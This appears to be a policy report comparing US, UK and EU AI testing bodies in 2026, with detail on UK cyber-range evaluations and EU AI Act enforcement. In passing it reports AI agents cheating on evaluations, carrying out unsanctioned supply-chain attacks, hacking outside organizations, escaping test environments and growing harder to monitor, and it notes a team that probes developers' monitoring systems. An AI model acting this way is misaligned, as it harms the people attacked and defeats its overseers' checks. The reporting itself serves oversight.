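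No reports on American models had been published since late 2024, so the instruction did not stop a regular series. It may have blocked reports that were in preparation, and it made new ones less likely.

New guidance continued to appear throughout the dispute. The center published its practices for handling AI incidents three weeks before the Associated Press story, and its draft on uplift studies 16 days after it. NIST (2026) also released a draft on November 9 that classifies attacks on AI systems, though it credited its own specialists in that field and didn't mention the center. But guidance can't replace test results. A hospital can use it to learn how to run a test, but not to find out how the model it is about to buy performed when government experts attacked it.

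Later in the same article, the news agency reported more accurately that Congress had begun asking in August why the center no longer published its reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. This would describe the situation in late 2026 fairly well if "certain" were changed to "American".

Developers could fill part of the gap by publishing what government testers found. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by CAISI. Readers can't tell from those documents whether the US center found less, arrived too late or asked for confidentiality.

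### Secrecy, speed and a civilian tester

Security officials have good reason to want control of the most sensitive findings. If testers discover that a model can break widely used banking software, publishing the finding could alert criminals before anyone has fixed the software. The NSA knows more than a civilian office about how capable attackers work, and it can compare a model's methods with secret intelligence. The new clearinghouse would also let the people who learn of a flaw work with those who can fix it. Cairncross therefore had a reasonable case for pausing publication while the agencies decided what was safe to release.

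That case is strongest for the details of an attack and much weaker for scores. Officials seem to have known this in July, when the joint report on Kimi K3 included leading American models' results on tasks such as turning software flaws into attacks. If those figures were safe to publish for comparison with a Chinese model, the need for secrecy alone can't justify withholding a similar summary of an American model. The government also didn't need to put the NSA in charge to keep a test secret, since the center's May agreements already allowed for classified work.

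White House advisers such as Sacks worried less about who did the testing than about how long it would take, warning that an overzealous process could slow deployment and hinder innovation. The center's own estimates give this argument some force, since they put the leading Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the best American ones in cyber capability. A full 90-day delay would have used up three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day delay would use up a quarter. But these are worst cases, because the government's access can overlap with a company's own preparations. A company that discovers a serious flaw after release may also lose more than a month.

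OpenAI argued for keeping a strong civilian tester. In the week of the order, it published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. Developers had practical reasons to prefer CAISI. Its staff can discuss problems with engineers who lack security clearances, and companies know in advance that the center will leave release decisions to them. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that under the new process, companies might worry that national security officials would consider a model risky and slow its release.

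OpenAI benefits from a tester that can't stop its products, but its argument still has merit. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks. A newly discovered software flaw can be useful for spying until someone fixes it, so the NSA, unlike a measurement agency, may have a motive to keep new flaws secret. The center's link with the NSA through the TRAINS taskforce weakens this contrast but doesn't remove it.

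### Predictability, politics and influence

The five senators based their complaint on competitiveness. They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that it gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models. A company that builds its customer service on an American model could lose access overnight because of an unexplained decision, but no government can take away a Chinese model that the company has downloaded. The senators also worried that American developers would hold back products out of caution, and they wanted Congress to put a public process into law.

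The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how large its effect is. The House Homeland Security Committee attributed the popularity of Chinese models to advantages, such as low cost, that existed before the summer's restrictions. The senators' argument is stronger for foreign customers, because the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 singled out foreign nationals. Their letter also shows that people who want careful testing and people who want to sell more American AI can agree to demand published rules.

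Critics outside government fear that politics will influence the results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to the choice of Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, for the new task force. He thinks choosing them frames model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also thinks such consequential decisions need a public explanation.

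No one has produced a test result that officials altered. The critics' best evidence is about who leads the tests. If the officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal were right about Burns, a quarrel with a company determined who would lead the tests of that company's models and its competitors', and any later head of the center would have noticed. The decisions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also point to the risk that politicians will ignore test results rather than alter them, which is different from the risk critics usually describe.

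That risk is also the best argument for the move towards the White House. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It has had only about $10 million a year in appropriations. Keeping its distance protects nobody if the center learns of major decisions after they are made. If three of its senior officials had been working for Kratsios and Cairncross in June, they might at least have been present when the administration decided what to do about Anthropic's models.

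But the gain might go mainly to those three people. The center is small, has had no permanent director since July and would lose some of its remaining leaders to another building. Its influence also depends on outsiders believing its results. They are likely to discount a favourable report on an American model if the evaluators answer to officials whose job includes keeping the country ahead in AI. The White House could reduce that doubt by letting the center publish on a fixed schedule, without political approval of each report. None of the plans reported by early December included such a rule.

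## The UK AI Security Institute and its cyber tests

The UK institute kept publishing test results for American models throughout the 2026 dispute in Washington. It has several times the US center's budget and is not tasked with helping British companies compete. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what the British body does. In the institute's cyber tests, AI agents have completed whole attacks on simulated company networks.

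### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI also moved there, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

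The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but it may lose staff because of the reorganization. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that random reorganizations make civil servants leave, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, called the decision to scrap DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time.

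On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government wrote that the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

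Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and it largely didn't. Posts by the institute (AISI) since then include research on whether chatbots misinform voters and on how a question's wording makes a model more likely to flatter the user. The American institute's work narrowed more four months after Kyle's statement, because Lutnick also dropped whole assignments.

The institute had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. By mid-2026 it had more than three times as many staff as the US center, according to Transformer. It has recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Recruits from AI companies know how developers build and test models, though some of them now assess their former employers' products.

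The institute's closest partner in cyber work is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on security and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for businesses. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. According to Transformer, such links give the institute more influence across government than its American counterpart has. They also bring it close to GCHQ, which may share the NSA's motive for keeping new software flaws secret.

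### Six times the money, or eight

DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the institute in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four years. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), republished from the Associated Press, the institute's budget is about eight times the US center's, but Transformer puts it at "almost six times".

Neither outlet gave the British sum it used, but the American sums differ. The Associated Press counted the $10 million that the center receives each year. Transformer counted about $15 million, because it added half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Raconteur converted £500 million to about $669 million, which is $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the ratios are:

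| UK institute's budget | US center at $10 million | US center at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million, from 2026–27 (about $80 million) | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| £66 million, in 2025–26 (about $88 million) | 8.8 | 5.9 |

The Associated Press therefore probably used the £60 million budget, and Transformer the £66 million one. Most of the difference between their ratios comes from the loan. Eight is the better ratio for regular funding, because the loan runs out. The ratio between what each body could spend in 2026 was between five and six.

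Neither ratio compares spending on tests alone, because the institute also pays for outside research. Its Alignment Project, for example, has raised £27 million with partners and supports 60 projects on making AI systems do what people intend. The US center can draw on the rest of NIST for some of its expertise. If the institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, it has less than twice as much money per employee.

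DSIT described the £60 million as enough to maintain current operations. The budget stays at that level for four years, so with inflation of 2% a year, it would be worth about £57 million in first-year prices by the fourth year. Cyber tests have meanwhile become more expensive to run, because newer models keep making progress when testers let them work for longer.

### Access by agreement

No law obliges a developer to give the institute a model. The UK has no comprehensive AI law, and the government has not introduced the widely expected AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The institute relies on voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and an agreement with Microsoft from May 2026. In exchange, developers get skilled testers. One of the institute's teams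 attacks the systems that AI companies use to monitor their models and tells the companies where the monitoring fails.

In September 2026 this arrangement broke down for a few weeks. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models.

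Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, defended its position in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that it still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He said the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in what the whole industry can do. His answer is fair if the missing model resembles ones the institute has already tested, but it is less reassuring about Mythos, because an earlier model in that series produced the institute's most alarming cyber results.

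The institute soon regained access. On October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that it had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But the episode showed that a foreign government can interrupt the institute's work with a request to two companies. A British testing law would only partly solve this. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, but it could hardly force an American company to hand over a model that the White House had asked the company not to share abroad.

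### Single-skill tasks and simulated networks

The institute's simpler cyber tests include capture-the-flag tasks. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable practice computer, and the model has to exploit a weakness to get it. Each task tests one skill, such as breaking into a website or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Marking is easy because testers only have to check whether the model produced the right text.

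AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 96 single-skill tasks, of which the institute uses 70 to compare models over time. In the 2026 comparison, each model had five attempts at each task. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 suit practitioners, and 8 require ten or more years' experience. Because the top level has only eight tasks, replacing one or two could noticeably change a model's score at that level.

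An AI model that completes single-skill tasks may still fail to carry out a full cyberattack. Mahmoud Ghanem of the institute said in a talk that such tasks lack realism and complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). The institute therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of practice machines.

"The Last Ones", the range that the testers used for Kimi K3, has its machines in four sections. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering unfamiliar software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack's 32 steps fall into nine groups, and that the model uses a simple agent program with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools.

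Testers record how many steps the model completes before it finishes or reaches its token limit, usually 100 million. The steps come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck at step 12 never attempts step 20, which it may have been able to do. The institute also cannot always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

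The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each single-skill task. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked specialists to estimate the rest. These times put very different tasks on a common scale, although AI models sometimes fail at tasks people do quickly and succeed at tasks people find hard.

The institute then works out the longest tasks that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. If a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, its time horizon is half an hour at 80% reliability and two hours at 50%. These times are how long a person would need, and the model may be much faster or slower. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 80% horizon was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

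For this measure the institute gives models only 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the budget for a range. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. The cap allows a fair comparison between old and new models, but a real attacker can pay for more tokens, so the horizons understate what the models can do.

The human times for the ranges are rougher. For "The Last Ones", the abstract of *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours, while the institute's later posts give 20. According to the abstract, the best run at that time completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which would take a person about 6 of the 14 hours (43%).

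### Results to the spring of 2026

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the 80% horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

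Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest single-skill tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the testers removed the token cap. The tests show that both models' time horizons are long, but they cannot measure how long, because the hardest task takes an expert only 12 hours. The institute had a similar problem in biology, where the best models now far exceed its PhD-level baseline on written questions.

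The ranges still distinguished between the strongest models. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 runs, and that it averaged 22 steps.

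In May the institute published results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, and for GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version never did, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

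### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs are too few to give precise success rates, so the table includes a 95% Wilson interval for each result. This interval is a standard way to show the range of true success rates that fit a small sample.

| Model on "The Last Ones" | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
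| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. Overlap alone does not prove that the versions are equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If they were equally good and finished nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The later version also did better on "Cooling Tower", so it probably is better, but calling it twice as good would be an overstatement. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview have identical scores, but their true success rates could differ widely.

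Even the gap between no successes and three is uncertain, because the intervals for Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview overlap too. The average step counts, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, are better evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model because they draw on every run, including failed ones.

The institute would need about 42 runs of each version to distinguish reliably between true success rates of 30% and 60%. It has put the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 42 runs would cost roughly $3,600. Newer models may cost more, and staff have to check the records, but more runs of the most important tests look affordable for a body with £60 million a year.

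Extra runs would not remove errors caused by cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a flag in a file the testers forgot to delete gets the same mark as one that breaks in, unless someone reads the record of what it did. The institute has since released a tool to help evaluators follow an agent's work.

### From July to December 2026

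In July the institute published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. On single-skill tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gave the range result less weight because it has so few ranges. It concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The US center's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2, based on different tests, supports the lower end of the institute's estimate.

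A full run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' listed prices. V4 Pro was also much less capable, performing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and the institute did not test how far a model gets with that many attempts.

The institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with the US center that month. In September it turned to a new set of simulations that test whether a model will attack without permission, unlike "The Last Ones", where testers tell the model to attack. In the new simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In 2026 the institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during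 one of its own cyber tests.

By the end of October, the institute had published no results for Gemini 4 Argon. Its newest posts that month included two on biological AI tools and one on the technical practices it considers most urgent for AI developers.

### A network without defenders

"The Last Ones" has no defenders, and the test does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access, and it later did the same for Kimi K3.

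A company with an active security team could notice an intruder at step 5, change the stolen password and disconnect the machine. The range does not test whether a model could move quietly enough to avoid this, recover if it happened, or get into the network in the first place. Its builders also planted weaknesses so that there is a way through, which a real network may not have.

Other researchers have added defenders to their own ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI agent took over 11 of the 13 machines it had found on one simulated company network in a little over four hours. But in one set-up where other AI models acted as defenders, the attacker captured no flags. Its ranges and rules differed from the institute's, so the result cannot be applied directly to the institute's scores, but it suggests that a model's success rate on an undefended network may be a poor guide to its chances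 against a defended one.

The results still matter, because many small businesses, schools and clinics have no security team. An attacker can also try many targets. If a model had a 30% chance of breaking into each of five weakly defended networks, and the outcomes were independent, it would break into at least one 83% of the time. With an 11% chance, the bottom of the interval for the first Mythos Preview, it would do so about 44% of the time.

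In April and May the institute said it was working on tougher ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. These should also help it tell the newest models apart, because undefended ranges will soon stop showing differences between them if completion rates keep rising.

### Testing, standards and growth in different offices

On paper, Britain separates testing from standards and promotion more clearly than the United States does. The British Standards Institution publishes the country's formal technical standards and represents it in international standards organizations. The National Physical Laboratory develops the measurement methods on which many standards depend. In its 2025 budget plan, DSIT allocated a separate £131 million for 2026–27 to the National Measurement System, the group of laboratories that includes the National Physical Laboratory. That was more than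 twice the AI Security Institute's allocation. In the United States, NIST works on testing, measurement and standards.

The institute influences standards. In its research agenda, AISI describes turning its findings into "best practices, standards, and protocols" and bringing developers and governments together around them. Its October post on technical practices is part of the same effort. But its advice is optional, and it has no official duty to win international standards for British companies. Foreign governments therefore have less reason to suspect that AISI's test methods favour British products.

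The separation from growth policy is weaker. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services and help the economy. The Sovereign AI unit, another part of the government, negotiated the agreement, but DSIT now had a growth partnership with a company whose models its institute tested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised both relationships in the same press release.

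According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute's £240 million over four years is part of the £2 billion (12%) for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for jobs, skills and economic growth through AI. Ministers can argue that testing encourages people to adopt AI by building trust in it. But when testers find a serious flaw in a model that the government wants to use, publishing the finding honestly may slow adoption.

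Burnham's reorganization brought security testing and industry promotion closer together. The Cabinet Office now runs AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the institute. Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The same two departments oversee the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. In mid-2026 Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. She could bring test results straight to the prime minister, but she also had to advise a government that wanted AI to succeed.

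The institute's published work so far gives little sign that this has softened its findings. It depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview but still reported that the model could carry out complete attacks, and it published its unfavourable results on GPT-6 Astra the same month OpenAI released the model. However, outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish, and the companies it has criticized are mostly American. It would face a harder test if it found a dangerous capability in a product of a British company in which the Sovereign AI Fund had invested, such as Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs.

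### The case for a legal duty

Critics outside government have focused on the lack of legal powers. In October 2026, when Narayan announced plans for stronger protection against AI threats, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also said a duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as the operators of essential services. ITPro reported her comments in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI bill.

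In August, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider a law forcing developers to submit models for testing before release, but that he cared more about public safety than about "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He called Britain's pre-release access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had the same. A few weeks later, the White House's request showed that Britain could easily lose this access.

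The institute's best argument for voluntary testing is the depth of access that developers give it. They have shared models with reduced safeguards, internal documents and the reasoning of their monitoring systems. A company that was legally required to take part might hand over the minimum and send its lawyers to the meetings. A law could avoid some of this by requiring only basic access and enough time to run standard tests, and leaving anything further to agreement. The institute would then know about every major model sold in Britain, but it would also begin to look like a regulator, and its researchers and the developers' engineers might talk less freely.

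## The EU AI Office: enforcement and promotion in one office

The European Union already has the legal duty that British critics want. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots), evaluate the models and have them taken off the market. Developers who don't comply face fines. The office is part of DG CONNECT, the digital department of the EU's executive, the European Commission. The office is also responsible for helping European AI companies compete.

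### From a request to a fine

The enforcement powers come from the 2024 AI Act, as amended in July 2026. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) for the documents it must keep and any other information needed to check whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

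If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, particularly after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a software connection or other technical means.

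Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million could in theory lose 30% of its turnover. The Commission must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and let it respond to preliminary findings. It must also take account of the company's commitments, including those under a code of practice. The EU's Court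 of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls its technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office's daily work may therefore closely resemble the UK institute's, except that a company that stops cooperating with the office risks a fine.

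### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. The office led the drafting, with input from AI developers, scientists and other experts. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code. A company that hasn't signed must show that it meets its legal duties in another way.

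The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies to the most advanced models and covers biological, chemical and cyber tests. Its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's own list, which adds threats to fundamental rights.

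A signatory writes a framework that explains how it will measure these risks and how much risk it will accept. It then tests each model, estimates how likely and how serious the possible harms are, and sends the office a report on the results and the safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on sale. It must usually let qualified outside evaluators test the model too. The chapter allows exceptions, for instance when the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents.

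Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office enforces rules using definitions that providers partly set themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. If one company spends ten hours trying to break its biological safeguards and another spends a hundred, both can report that they found no universal jailbreak, but the second result is much more reassuring. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

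According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. That would give the EU closer access than most evaluators have today, but the teams would still need agreed criteria for judging what they saw.

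### Who would run the tests

The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists the office's six units and two advisers. One unit works on AI safety and another on regulation and compliance. The other four work on research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

In 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, more than 40 of them were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides further support, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos.

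The office took a long time to find leaders. Its safety unit had no head until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked in digital policy for two decades, took the post (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office also had no lead scientific adviser until it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, in 2026. It had more success hiring researchers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names early recruits from Google and the UK institute.

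Whether 40 people are enough depends on how much of the companies' work the office means to check, since reading a company's safety report takes far fewer people than repeating its tests. A report by Pour Demain, one of the nonprofits behind the open letter, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

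So far the office seems to have done much more reading than testing. In May 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, promised that it would "evaluate and test" general-purpose AI together with developers and scientists, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September 2026. By early December there was no public sign that the office had run or commissioned an evaluation under Article 92. Although it has the strongest legal right to test models, it has published nothing comparable to the UK institute's cyber results or the US center's reports on Chinese models.

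### The first requests

The office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's account is probably closer to the documents, since his firm represents providers in the EU.

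One set of requests dealt with safety and security, including how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen said they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

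The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding. Under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, with no exception for simple requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. For some other AI systems that the office supervises, a simple request is optional, and only a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

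Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report, said the Commission had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

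On November 6 the office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If so, the office can't rely on the reporting duty alone to stay informed.

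The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, unnamed sources said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has not found an infringement or imposed a fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

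### Models that escape before release

A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think it doesn't apply to a model that escaped during an internal test.

An unnamed Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, gave a different reading. The Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing their most advanced models. The infringement would then be a poor risk assessment, regardless of what the agent did afterwards.

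If the exemption covers everything before release, the duty to assess risks from development has little effect on new models. But if an escape is enough to end the exemption, a company can't know in advance which of its experiments the Act covers. The exemption's scope also matters for ordinary evaluations. The UK institute often gets models before release, but the EU's power to demand access is strongest once a model is on sale.

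### Helping European companies

The first sentence of the office's page mentions both support for the "development and adoption" of trustworthy AI and protection against risks. The office's tasks include encouraging AI businesses in order to improve the EU's competitiveness and economic growth, and giving companies access to sandboxes, where they can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It also supports the Apply AI Strategy, which aims to get more European firms to use AI, and GenAI4EU, which develops new uses in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector.

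Under the plans that BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI* described in 2024, the research and robotics unit also funds AI development, and the innovation unit helps set up AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. This support is more direct than the US center's guidelines and tests.

Some individual jobs and meetings also cover both duties. Abate advises on both innovation and the assessment of general-purpose models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The agenda for the AI Board's meeting on November 18, 2026 included both industry uptake of AI and policing the market.

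### Late standards and the Omnibus

The clearest case of competitiveness affecting enforcement involves the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants. If a company builds one on another company's general-purpose model, each company has its own duties.

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are voluntary and which the Commission requests from European standards organizations, mainly CEN and CENELEC. The AI Office coordinates with these organizations. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers. Without the standards, a small firm might have to work out for itself what "sufficient accuracy" means for its product, without knowing whether the authorities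 would agree.

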